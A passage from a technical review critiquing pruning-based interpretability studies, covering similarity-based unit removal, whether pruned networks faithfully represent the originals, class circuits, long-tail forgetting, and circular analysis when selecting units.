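1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of activation maps, taking the sums over all pixels.
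2. Match each unit with the unit most similar to it, and keep only the matches whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Go through these matches. If neither unit has gone yet, choose one of the two at random and set all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
4. Train the remaining weights further from their current values, then start again with step 1.

In the skull network, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343. Do and colleagues report that the remaining maps show clearer shapes and consistent left–right symmetry. They drew the maps on a fixed colour scale from −1 to 1, so rescaling each map separately cannot explain the improvement.

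The rule can count two maps as redundant when they have almost nothing in common. Its threshold is 1 divided by the number of active units in the layer, so with 20 active units it is only 0.05. Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and unrelated maps that average zero have a similarity of about 0. Cosine similarity also doesn't subtract each map's mean, so two maps that both hover around 1, with unrelated ripples of standard deviation 0.2, have a similarity of 0.96. But the rule never matches a map with its exact negative, because their similarity is −1, even though either could replace the other if the outgoing weights changed sign.

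The sizes of the pruned networks suggest that almost every unit was matched with another. The skull network had 1,404 weights after one round, about a quarter of the original number, and 343 at the end, about a sixteenth. Halving the width of every layer would also cut the weights to about a quarter, because the number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths. Each round therefore probably removed half the units in each layer, whether or not they were close copies. The rule ensures that a unit and its closest match aren't both kept, but otherwise it is close to random removal.

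### What the comparison with other methods measured

Do and colleagues compared their method with three standard ones at the same number of weights: Lottery Ticket pruning, Wanda and LLM-Pruner. The last two were designed for language models. To score each network, they added 0.5 to one non-zero weight at a time, redrew the picture, and used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, to compare it with the original. The score is the share of weights that can be changed this way without the picture losing its meaning. For example, a picture of a skull must still look like a skull.

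The three rival methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Similarity-based pruning always scored above 0, and its scores were higher with better optimisers. The table gives single scores, with no spread over repeated runs.

Do and colleagues describe the judging inconsistently. In their account of the score, "Yes" means that the object is still recognisable, but in the prompt they print, it means that the picture has changed in a meaningful way. This may be a slip in the description, but if they scored the answers to that prompt as their account describes, high scores would indicate fragile pictures rather than robust ones.

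The score also does not measure order in the maps. A weight passes the test if it has no visible effect or if it changes the skull in a sensible way. The test covers only the finished picture, so the claim that the hidden maps are symmetric depends on visual inspection.

Equal numbers of weights don't make the comparison fair either. Lottery Ticket pruning and Wanda delete individual weights, so their networks can keep many more units, each with fewer connections. Similarity-based pruning deletes whole units and leaves narrow layers. Its higher scores might come entirely from the narrow layers, not from the use of similarity. For the skull, most of the rival networks that Do and colleagues show have about 1,400 weights, so they match the size of the network after the first round of similarity-based pruning, not the final one, which has 343.

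The most useful baseline would have been to remove half the units in every layer at random, then retrain in the same way. Without it, nobody can tell whether the similarity rule contributed anything.

### Did pruning reveal the order or help to create it?

Do and colleagues retrained the network after every round of removal, and they show the maps only after retraining. The symmetric maps may have been in the original network, or retraining may have produced them once the network was small. Retraining started from the surviving weights' existing values, so some of the original structure probably survived. But several of their results suggest that retraining produced much of the symmetry.

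The skull network had 12 layers. With 11 or 13, the same procedure gave disorderly maps, and Do and colleagues write that the orderly structure completely disappeared. Networks of all three depths have room for redundant units, so if removing redundancy were enough to uncover order, adding or removing one layer should hardly matter. Do and colleagues also searched for the best depth for each new picture, starting from an estimate based on how well the picture compresses. The orderly examples are thus the best of several attempts, and are weak evidence about a typical gradient-trained network.

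Do and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave its other weights new random values, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting maps had left–right symmetry, though the organisation was partial and depended on the training settings. Sparse wiring and training can evidently produce symmetric maps that were not inherited from an unpruned network. But when Kumar and colleagues trained the original, unlayered form of the evolved skull network, all three runs got stuck before they could draw the skull.

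Do and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. They argue that among all weight settings that fit a picture, the share with an orderly organisation shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. On this account, wide networks are disorderly because training rarely reaches an orderly solution, not because extra units hide one. The theory is only a rough guide, however, because the paper gives different values for this share. For a picture with three basic parts, drawn by a network with two layers of six units, the share is at most 0.56 by the printed formula and 0.0026 in the accompanying table, while they expect nearly 1 in the text.

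Do and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that combine three striped patterns. Orderly solutions were most common with six units per layer and became rarer in wider layers. But they judged each network by averaging, over all active units in its first hidden layer, how selectively each unit responded to single patterns. A layer with six perfectly selective units and 90 mixed ones would not count as orderly. The test therefore cannot distinguish a layer without order from one in which a few orderly units are hidden.

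Sheppard and colleagues obtained more regular maps without removing any units. While a network learned to draw the butterfly, they also trained a small autoencoder to compress its activations, and penalised the network when the compression failed. In one version, the autoencoder had to compress each unit's map into two numbers. The resulting network had many regular maps, many of them redundant. A network can therefore have both redundancy and visible order, and gradient descent can produce such order when training rewards it. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

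### The missing experiment

A direct test would apply omission alone to the gradient-trained network. Omission cannot make any unit more symmetric, so it can only change the proportion of orderly maps in the figure. That proportion would rise only if the units that matter most to the drawing were more symmetric than the others.

That requires a number for symmetry. One candidate is the correlation *r* between a unit's map and its mirror image. Any map is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when reflected, and an odd part, which changes sign. If *V*<sub>e</sub> and *V*<sub>o</sub> are the variances of the two parts over a symmetric grid of pixels, then

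*r* = (*V*<sub>e</sub> − *V*<sub>o</sub>)/(*V*<sub>e</sub> + *V*<sub>o</sub>).

A symmetric map has *r* = 1, a map of the coordinate *x* has *r* = −1, and a map that mixes the two parts equally has *r* = 0. Because *r* is a correlation, a faint unit counts as much as a strong one, so the researcher should also add up *V*<sub>e</sub> over all kept units and divide by their total variance. For a complete layer, this ratio stays the same however the features are rotated among the units, so it can also detect order that isn't visible in single units.

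A low *r* need not mean disorder. Lehman and Stanley use the function |*x*| as an example of something a ReLU network can represent in a unified way. The simplest such network adds the outputs of two units, one computing max(0, *x*) and the other max(0, −*x*). The sum is symmetric, but each unit has *r* = −0.6. A researcher who kept only symmetric maps would discard both units, which together make up the whole mechanism. The evolved networks are therefore needed as a reference for how much symmetry an orderly network has in each layer.

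The researcher would then choose units in three ways, keeping the same number from every layer each time. The first keeps the units whose ablation does the most damage to the picture. The second removes near-copies, using a much stricter threshold than 0.05. The third chooses units at random and is repeated many times. The symmetry figures have to cover all the kept units, not just the best-looking ones.

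On average, random selections of units have the same mean *r* as the complete layer. Suppose a layer has 20 units and *r* has a standard deviation of 0.3 across them. The mean of five randomly chosen units then has a standard deviation of about 0.12 across selections. If the five most important units had a mean *r* 0.1 above the layer's, that would not be evidence of hidden order, but a difference of 0.4 would be hard to attribute to chance.

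Removing near-copies can raise or lower the mean *r*. If a layer has two different symmetric units (*r* = 1) and eight copies of one irregular unit (*r* = 0), removing the extra copies raises the mean from 0.2 to 0.67. If it instead has eight copies of one symmetric unit and two different irregular units, removing the extra copies lowers the mean from 0.8 to 0.33. The remaining maps are unchanged in both cases. The network with many redundant, regular maps that Sheppard and colleagues trained might well look less orderly after near-copies are removed.

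The early and middle layers are the most informative. Units near the output have maps that resemble the skull, so the important ones will tend to be symmetric simply because the skull is. Each network draws only one picture, so there are no held-out pictures to test, but the researcher can repeat the analysis with new starting weights and extend the maps beyond the edge of the picture. Lehman and Stanley note that most ReLU networks trained on |*x*| within a limited interval fail to continue it systematically outside that interval.

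To find out what retraining adds, the researcher can then delete the same units from the running network and measure symmetry before the deletion, straight after it, and after retraining. Deletion reveals symmetry that the important units already had in the intact network, whereas symmetry that appears only after retraining is acquired by the smaller network. Comparing the three selections after retraining would also show whether the similarity rule does better than chance.

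As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a run of this experiment. Sheppard and colleagues mention two other recent contributions to the dispute. One is Kevin Xu's 2026 undergraduate thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks*, which applies image-analysis measures such as total variation to the activation maps. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for maps with fine ripples. It could complement a measure of symmetry, since a smooth map can still be lopsided, but it grows with the strength of the unit, so it also depends on how the researcher scales the maps. The other is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which they cite as suggesting that representations are easier to understand than researchers once thought.

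Sheppard and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands what makes a representation good well enough to tell a fractured one from one that is merely unfamiliar. The narrower question of whether the important units are more symmetric can be answered without that understanding. Kumar and colleagues have released their code and the three evolved networks, and Do and colleagues trained each of their networks in less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so the experiment would require few resources.

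## Is what a pruned network shows true of the original network?

Much of the evidence on pruning and structure comes from studies that analysed a pruned network in place of the original. Researchers might find that the pruned network has a unit that detects wheels, or a small set of connections that recognises dogs. Such a finding holds for the original only if the two networks are alike in the relevant respect, and most studies check whether they are alike in accuracy.

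### Are the units of a pruned network easier to interpret?

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning makes units easier or harder to interpret. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from three random starts. In each round of pruning, they removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network.

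They scored the units by network dissection, which compares a unit's activation map with images in which people have labelled every pixel by colour, texture, object or scene. A unit's mask consists of the positions where its activation is in its top 0.5 per cent. The unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its mask and the concept's pixels is more than 5 per cent of the area the two cover together. This is a loose criterion, since two regions of equal size need to share only about a tenth of their area.

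Pruning never increased the number of detectors among the 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number stayed level until about 17 per cent of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy.

Although the number of detectors stayed steady, many of the individual detectors changed. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70 per cent of those detected the same concept. Only about 56 per cent of the original detectors therefore kept their concept, so a researcher who labelled units in the pruned network could not safely apply those labels to the same units in the original. Some of this change may come from the retraining, but no unpruned network was retrained for comparison.

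In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) reached a more mixed result with a different measure. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a network's answer depends on, and measured how much of the highlighting fell inside the object's outline. They looked for "sweet spots", levels of pruning at which both this score and accuracy improve. ResNet18 had one with 15 per cent of its weights removed, and ResNet50 at 25.8 per cent. Of the two vision transformers they tested, SwinV2 had a partial sweet spot at 50 per cent, where one of the scores got worse, and ViT-B/32 had none. They concluded that pruning generally degrades interpretability, with exceptions that depend on the network's architecture and size.

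Higher saliency-map scores at some pruning levels are weak evidence that pruning clarifies anything. With several kinds of map, two scores and many levels of pruning, some combinations will improve by luck. The scoring also rewards maps for highlighting the object, even if the network relies on something else. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate saliency map highlights the water and scores badly. A higher score after pruning could therefore mean that the network now relies more on the object, rather than that the map gives a clearer view of the original network.

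Pruning can create some of the modular structure that an analyst then finds in the pruned network. Zhang measured how much more cleanly a vision transformer's weights split into clusters than shuffled copies of the same weights did. This modularity gap was 0.27 in the original network, 0.54 after pruning 70 per cent of the weights, and 1.03 after pruning 90 per cent. Most of the increase at 70 per cent came from the pattern of deleted weights. When the shuffled copies kept that pattern, the gap was only 0.33.

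Pruning did not make the network's decisions simpler either. For each of 100 classes, Zhang extracted a circuit, a small set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decisions about that class while all other nodes are held at their mean activations. When the circuits matched their own models' decisions equally well, they contained on average 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the original model and 15.6 to 15.9 per cent in the pruned models.

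One common test of saliency maps deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and counts a fast drop in the model's confidence as a sign of a good map. The pruned models scored better on this test, but their confidence also fell faster when pixels were deleted in random order, so the better scores don't show that the maps improved. The map's advantage over random deletion shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 in a model with 90 per cent of its weights removed.

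### Pruning for a single image

A unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a picture of what excites it blends them into something unrecognisable. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and Alistarh (2023) try to separate these responses by pruning a copy of the network for one image at a time. They run slightly altered versions of the image through the network and record each layer's inputs *X* and outputs *Y*. For each layer, they look for sparse weights *W* that minimise ‖*WX* − *Y*‖², so that the layer produces nearly the same outputs for this image with far fewer connections. They then apply an ordinary visualisation method to the pruned copy.

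One example is a network that outputs "yes" for points inside either of two circles, one large and one small. A search for the input that most strongly activates the output unit always ended near the centre of the large circle, so it missed the unit's response to the small one. Pruning the network for a point in the small circle made the search end there instead. Both results are correct, but each shows only part of what the unit does.

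Soltani Moakhar and colleagues checked their conclusions against the original network, which few pruning studies do. They showed 24 volunteers a visualisation of a class unit in ResNet-50 and asked which of two regions of a photograph activated the unit. The unpruned network's activations determined the correct answer. With ordinary visualisations, volunteers chose correctly in 56.7 per cent of cases and were undecided in 22.9 per cent. With visualisations from pruned copies of the network, they were correct in 69.8 per cent and undecided in 12.6 per cent.

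Another test used networks trained to misclassify any photograph with a certain emoji on it, so the pixels responsible for the error were known. Pruning raised the average accuracy of ten kinds of saliency map from 90.1 to 95.8, on a scale where 50 is chance.

These are good reasons to believe that the pictures show something true about the original network. But the "correct" regions in the study with volunteers were estimated with another saliency method. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also chose how much to prune each layer by maximising the accuracy of saliency maps in cases with known answers. These settings also worked on two other sets of images, but a researcher applying the method to a very different network has no known answers for tuning it.

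A pruned network can match the original's output on an image and still work differently. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) examined methods that look for the smallest set of units that preserves a network's response to one input, and found that this set can include units that were inactive in the original network for that input.

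Suppose unit C computes max(0, A − B), and for one image A is 1 and B is 2, so C outputs 0. If the search removes B, C outputs 1, which may compensate for the search's other removals. In that case the search keeps C as part of the "critical pathway", although C did not fire for this image in the original network.

Khakzar and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case of this problem, a pruning method that removes the least important active unit at each step and never a silent one. In VGG-16, with 10 per cent of the units left, about 69 per cent of those remaining had been silent in the original network. About 8 per cent of the units selected by a published method they tested were also silent, even with its more favourable starting values. When they generated images to excite the network through the pruned pathways, most pathways produced something like noise.

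Their alternative is to score each unit's contribution in the intact network, for instance with the gradient estimate, and keep the top scorers. A silent unit scores zero and is never selected. With 2 per cent of the units left, the images generated for a photograph of figs still showed figs. One limitation is that the score, by definition, counts silence as no contribution. It would miss the effect of a stripe detector whose silence leads the network to favour "horse" over "zebra".

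### Circuits that do better than the whole network

Pruning for a class lies between pruning for one image and pruning for the whole task. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) extracted 1,000 circuits from AlexNet, one for each ImageNet class. They pruned positive and negative connections separately, to keep the two in balance, and decided how much to prune from each layer by the effect on the error. The circuits needed 6 per cent of the network and were 2 per cent more accurate than the full network.

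On average, the 1,000 circuits kept about 93 per cent of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2 per cent in the sixth. The median connection in the sixth layer belonged to three circuits. Many connections in the later layers were used almost exclusively for living things or almost exclusively for objects.

The circuit's higher accuracy complicates the claim that it shows how AlexNet recognises a class. If the circuit did exactly what it does inside AlexNet, and the other connections had no influence on the decision, it would give the same answers as AlexNet, including the mistakes. Since it gets more images right, the missing connections must have been changing some of the answers. Running the circuit alone therefore doesn't simply reproduce part of AlexNet's computation, even though the circuit's connections come from AlexNet.

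Interference between classes could explain this. Connections that help to recognise wolves may push some pictures of dogs towards the wrong answer, and removing those connections would prevent this. If so, the improvement is due to real interference in AlexNet, but a diagram of the dog circuit omits that interference, which is part of how AlexNet classifies dogs.

The search itself could also be responsible. Zhang points out that a circuit trained on the correct labels is rewarded for correcting the model's mistakes, so it can follow rules that the model doesn't use. It may even favour its own class, because a network that answers "dog" for every image classifies all the dogs correctly. Similarly, when Zhang tried to repair a pruned model by restoring weights according to the direction of their effect on one class, the share of other classes' images that the model assigned to that class rose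 by 60 to 88 percentage points.

For this reason, Zhang trained circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, right or wrong, on images of the class and of other classes, so a circuit gains nothing by being more accurate than the model.

### Unfamiliar and rare inputs

A simplified model that behaves like the original on ordinary inputs may behave differently on others. In the nested-bracket experiments described earlier, four dimensions were enough for familiar patterns but not for new ones. Those experiments used tiny models and an artificial language, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier in the text) at a time, keeping 16 directions of variation.

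The largest effect came from an attention head that helps the model copy names from earlier in the code. When the original model correctly predicted the next character of a repeated name, the simplified model made the same prediction in 75 per cent of cases in Java, but in as few as 61 per cent in programming languages it was not trained on. On Java code with deeper nesting than in training, the simplified models matched the original about as well as on ordinary Java. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore may not match it on another.

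A simplified model can also mislead by outperforming the original. In the bracket models, Friedman and colleagues replaced the normal attention pattern, which spreads over several earlier brackets, with one that selects only the highest-scoring bracket. This version did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

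Even on data similar to the training data, pruning mostly harms accuracy on particular classes and images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and the test images for which the copies' most common answer changed.

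| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The figures for light pruning are weak evidence of an effect. With 1,000 classes and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which hardly changed accuracy, gave 58 affected classes and changed the network's answers for 2,019 images. The figures at 70 and 90 per cent pruning are far higher. At 90 per cent, accuracy had dropped by only four points, yet the network's answer had changed for more than one image in ten.

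Those images were harder than average even before pruning. The unpruned networks correctly classified about 40 per cent of the images that Hooker and colleagues identified this way, compared with 77 per cent of the whole test set. Volunteers judged that 44 per cent of the identified images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 per cent of other images. The identified images were also more likely to show several objects or have a wrong label.

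Pruning is especially likely to harm performance on classes with few training examples. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions. The most common X-ray category had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. Performance generally fell sooner and further on rare classes, whether the researchers pruned by weight size, by either of two gradient-based scores, or at random.

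Random pruning also loses rare classes, so scores that favour common classes are not the only cause. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network has more backup features for conditions it has seen often. A rare condition depends on a few weights, and any method that deletes most of the network is likely to remove some of them. A pruned network may therefore lack what the original used to handle its rarest inputs, much as Mozer and Smolensky's smaller network lacked the unit for the exception.

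### Similar representations, different outputs

Comparing the hidden layers of the original and pruned networks directly doesn't reliably avoid these problems, because hidden layers can look alike even when the outputs differ. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight layers of one type from the language model Mistral-7B, without retraining it, and compared its results on two kinds of test.

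| Version of Mistral-7B | Multiple choice | Writing out an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Eight attention layers removed | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Eight feed-forward layers removed | 64.3 | 0.8 |

The version without eight attention layers seems an excellent substitute for the original on multiple-choice questions, but its score fell by two fifths when it had to write. Another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could still solve a simple word problem with four attention layers removed, but its answer broke down into strings of digits when eight were removed.

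To find the cause, He and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B and compared the hidden representations, the logits (one raw score per possible next token), and the probabilities computed from the logits before and after each removal. The hidden representations kept a high cosine similarity, except at the first and last layers. The logits also kept a high cosine similarity, but the probabilities often changed considerably.

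The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*), where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the token's logit and *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, each with a logit of 20 and therefore a probability of 50 per cent at *T* = 1. If pruning shifts the logits to 21 and 19, their cosine similarity to the old ones is still 0.999, but the probabilities become 88 and 12 per cent. The similarity stays high because the shift is small relative to the logits, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For small shifts Δ*z*, He and colleagues derive that the divergence between the old and new probabilities is about Var(Δ*z*)/(2*T*²), where the variance weights each token by its original probability.

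When the pruned model generates text, each word it picks becomes part of its input, so once it picks a different word from the original model, its text moves further from the original's. A multiple-choice question needs only one step and a comparison between a few options, so most of the shift in probabilities doesn't affect the answer.

The high cosine similarity between the hidden representations before and after pruning is also weak evidence that pruning preserved them, because a few dominant dimensions can determine this measure, as they did in GPT-2 and XLNet.

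The X-ray and skin classifiers are another case in which units stayed active after pruning but lost their effect on the output. After Khalid and colleagues removed 95 per cent of the weights by size, without retraining, 99 to 100 per cent of the gradients from the classifiers' outputs back to a late layer were practically zero. Units in that layer were still active, and in the ResNet-50 trained on X-rays, the share of near-zero activations fell from 58 to 3 per cent. A figure of the activation maps would have shown a highly active layer, although its units had almost no influence on the diagnosis. Pruning had probably deleted most of the weights between these units and the output.

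### Skills spread over many units

Researchers sometimes prune a general network to isolate one of its skills. The pruned network would give a faithful picture of that skill if the skill had its own units. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this on networks that learned two unrelated skills. Each skill was to report whether certain bits of an input string contained an odd or even number of ones. They ranked the hidden units by how much ablating each one affected the skill they wanted to keep, removed the lowest-ranked units, and briefly retrained the network on that skill alone.

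Removing as many units as the wanted skill could tolerate often left part of the unwanted skill recoverable with a little training. In networks with other random starting weights, the unwanted skill was permanently lost. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can thus differ in how far their skills share units, so a clean separation in one is no evidence of a clean separation in the other.

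Michaud and colleagues forced the two skills apart by training the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a unit towards zero together. Afterwards they could prune more units, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning. The resulting network has a small group of units for one skill, but the extra training moved the skill there. It would misrepresent the original network, in which the two skills shared units.

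They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, to specialise it in Python code. After moderate further training, removing random components worked about as well as removing those with the lowest gradient-based scores. They take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of Python units, or at least none that can be found with this score. Because the match appeared after further training, it supports that conclusion only weakly.

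### What equal accuracy guarantees

Accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether two networks behave alike. If the original network is right on a share *a* of the test inputs and the pruned network on a share *b*, they must disagree on at least |*a* − *b*| of the inputs and, when *a* + *b* is at least 1, can disagree on as many as 2 − *a* − *b*. Two networks that are each 90 per cent accurate may give the same answer every time, or different answers on a fifth of the inputs. Comparing their answers on each input shows how often they disagree. Shared mistakes are especially informative, because two networks can agree on correct answers just because both are good at the task.

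Even if a pruned network's outputs match the original's perfectly, the two networks may work differently inside. For example, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce nearly the same image of a skull but have very different activation maps.

If a pruned network has good accuracy, its remaining units, with their current weights, are enough for the task on the inputs tested. But the original network may still have relied on other units. In Mele and colleagues' layer of 30 units, for example, either of two types of unit could perform the task alone.

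A claim about structure therefore needs a test that involves both networks. In one such test, Zhang found each class's circuit in the original vision transformer, pruned 70 per cent of the model's weights without retraining, and then restored only the deleted weights inside the circuit. This recovered 93 per cent of the classes' loss in log probability for the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes recovered at most 42 per cent. Accuracy on the American alligator, the class with the largest loss, fell from 92 to 48 per cent after pruning and returned to 92 per cent when the weights in its own circuit were restored.

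## Can the choice of units create the structure one hoped to find?

Suppose a researcher expects a layer to separate animals from vehicles, keeps the units that respond most differently to the two, and plots the result. The plot will tend to show two groups even if the layer's activations are random numbers, because the researcher chose the units that best separate those groups. The researcher has used the same data to select the units and to measure the effect that guided the selection, which neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping.

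In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From one region they kept the voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions, and only then split the scans into a training set and a test set. A simple classifier identified both the kind of object and the judging task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. But the same procedure did equally well on random numbers, because the test data had already been used to select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the kind of object.

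The practice was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the affected result and the distortion may be small.

They also distinguish distorted results from the selective reporting of accurate ones. Both can happen with hidden units. The kept units may separate animals from vehicles only on the inputs used to choose them, which is distortion. If they separate the two on any inputs but most of the layer does something else, presenting only those units is selective reporting. Testing on held-out inputs reveals the distortion but not the selective reporting.

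### Twenty units from pure noise

In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 units, the activations are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher records the activations for 40 inputs, divides the inputs into two arbitrary groups of 20, and keeps the 20 units whose mean activation differs most between the groups.

For a single unit, the difference between the two group means has a variance of 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.316. The kept units are the 2 per cent with the most extreme differences. In a normal distribution, the most extreme 2 per cent of values are more than 2.33 standard deviations from zero, and on average 2.67, so the kept units differ between the groups by about 2.67 × 0.316 = 0.84. Their squared differences average 0.72, so 20 of them give a squared distance of 14.4 between the group centres, or a distance of 3.8.

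Within each group, the inputs scatter along the line between the centres with a standard deviation of about 1, so a boundary halfway along it would put only about one of the 40 inputs on the wrong side. The variance along this line is about 4.6, whereas the most variable direction in 20 columns of unselected noise usually has a variance below 3. The first principal component therefore runs close to the line, and a PCA plot shows two clusters.

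A PCA plot of all 1,000 units would not show the groups. Their centres are about 10 apart in the complete layer, but any other arbitrary split of the inputs would give centres about as far apart. The variance along the line between the centres is about 26, and the layer's principal components have variances from roughly 16 to 36, so this split does not stand out. Someone comparing the two plots would think that removing 980 units had uncovered a hidden structure.

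When new inputs are again divided arbitrarily, the groups have an average separation of zero along the same line. Their centres will still be about 1.4 apart in some direction, because chance produces a gap of that size for any 20 units.

The researcher could expose the problem by shuffling the group labels and selecting units again, because the new groups would also end up about 3.8 apart. Comparing the targeted selection with random removal would miss it. Twenty randomly chosen units also put the original groups about 1.4 apart, so the targeted selection would separate the groups more than practically every random one.

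The table shows how the distance between the centres depends on the number of units to choose from and the number of inputs. In every case, the researcher keeps 20 units and the two groups are equal in size.

| Units to choose from | 40 inputs | 400 inputs | 4,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no selection) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

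People who study artificial networks have an advantage here, because running another 4,000 images through a network costs far less than scanning another person. But the size of the smaller group limits how much the extra images help. If only 20 of the 4,000 inputs belong to a rare class, selecting 20 units out of 1,000 still puts that class about 2.7 from the rest. Correlation between units in real layers tends to weaken the effect, because it leaves fewer independent units to choose from.

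### Three hundred and sixty pictures

An analysis can become circular even if no importance score refers to the structure the researcher hopes to find. A researcher who tries five scores, six cut-offs, four layers and three kinds of plot has 360 pictures to choose from. If each has a 1 per cent chance of showing the structure by accident, 3.6 of them will show it on average. If the pictures were independent, the chance that at least one would show it would be 97 per cent. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but even 20 independent pictures would give an 18 per cent chance. Training the network from ten random starts raises the number of pictures to 3,600.

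Researchers can do this without intending to. *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, a study of flexibility in the analysis of brain scans, notes that researchers may adjust their settings when a result disagrees with earlier work, and stop once it looks right. They may also leave out the other analyses to save space or keep the story simple. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, some researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first.

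Judging plots by eye makes this worse. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. A researcher can reject a disorderly plot by assuming the cut-off was too loose, yet accept an orderly one without questioning the cut-off.

The 360 pictures can also differ for reasons other than chance. Mele and colleagues' layer contains both localised and oscillatory units, so researchers with opposite expectations about it could each find a cut-off that seems to confirm their own. Both pictures would appear again on new inputs, because the kept units really are of the type shown.

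Sometimes the structure is real but predictable from the task. A network trained to sort images into ten classes has to make those classes separable by its last hidden layer, so finding ten clusters there reveals nothing new, whichever units the researcher keeps. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a similar error in which neuroscientists present existing knowledge as a new finding because they don't test it against a model that already includes that knowledge. He estimates that this error has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

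### Units chosen to agree with people

Selecting units to match a target can be a sound method if the researcher tests the match on other data. Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, used it to compare the image classifier VGG-19 with human judgement. They had six sets of 120 images, and people had rated how similar the images in each set were to one another. The researchers computed the same similarities from the 4,096 units of the network's last hidden layer, then selected units in three steps:

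1. Leave out each unit in turn and measure how much worse the remaining units predict the human ratings.
2. Rank the units by this loss, and add them back one at a time from the top of the list.
3. Keep the set at which the prediction was best.

They did this on 96 images and tested the kept units on the other 24, repeating it five times so that every image was used once for testing. This is omission, since the network's weights stayed the same. The table shows the share of the variation in human ratings that the network's similarities explained on the test images.

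| Images | All 4,096 units | Selected units | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.41 | 605 |
| Various | 0.43 | 0.56 | 830 |

When Tarigopula and colleagues selected units to match brain scans, the match improved in 30 of 32 tests on different images seen by different people. A selection from pure noise could not have produced this improvement, because its advantage would have disappeared on the test images. The units chosen for animals also grouped a separate collection of 398 kinds of animal more tightly into birds, fish, reptiles and so on. The match to the brain scans was still weak, however. In the last hidden layer, the average correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.13, and a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of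 the variation.

The experiment therefore shows that the layer contains a subset of units for which the similarities between inputs resemble human judgements. It does not show whether the network itself is organised that way. In the earlier example of four shape units and four colour units, distances in the complete layer explain about half of the variation in the judgements of people who sort only by shape. Keeping only the shape units lets the distances explain all of it, including on new inputs. Keeping only the colour units does the same for people who sort only by colour, yet neither subset describes how the complete layer arranges its inputs.

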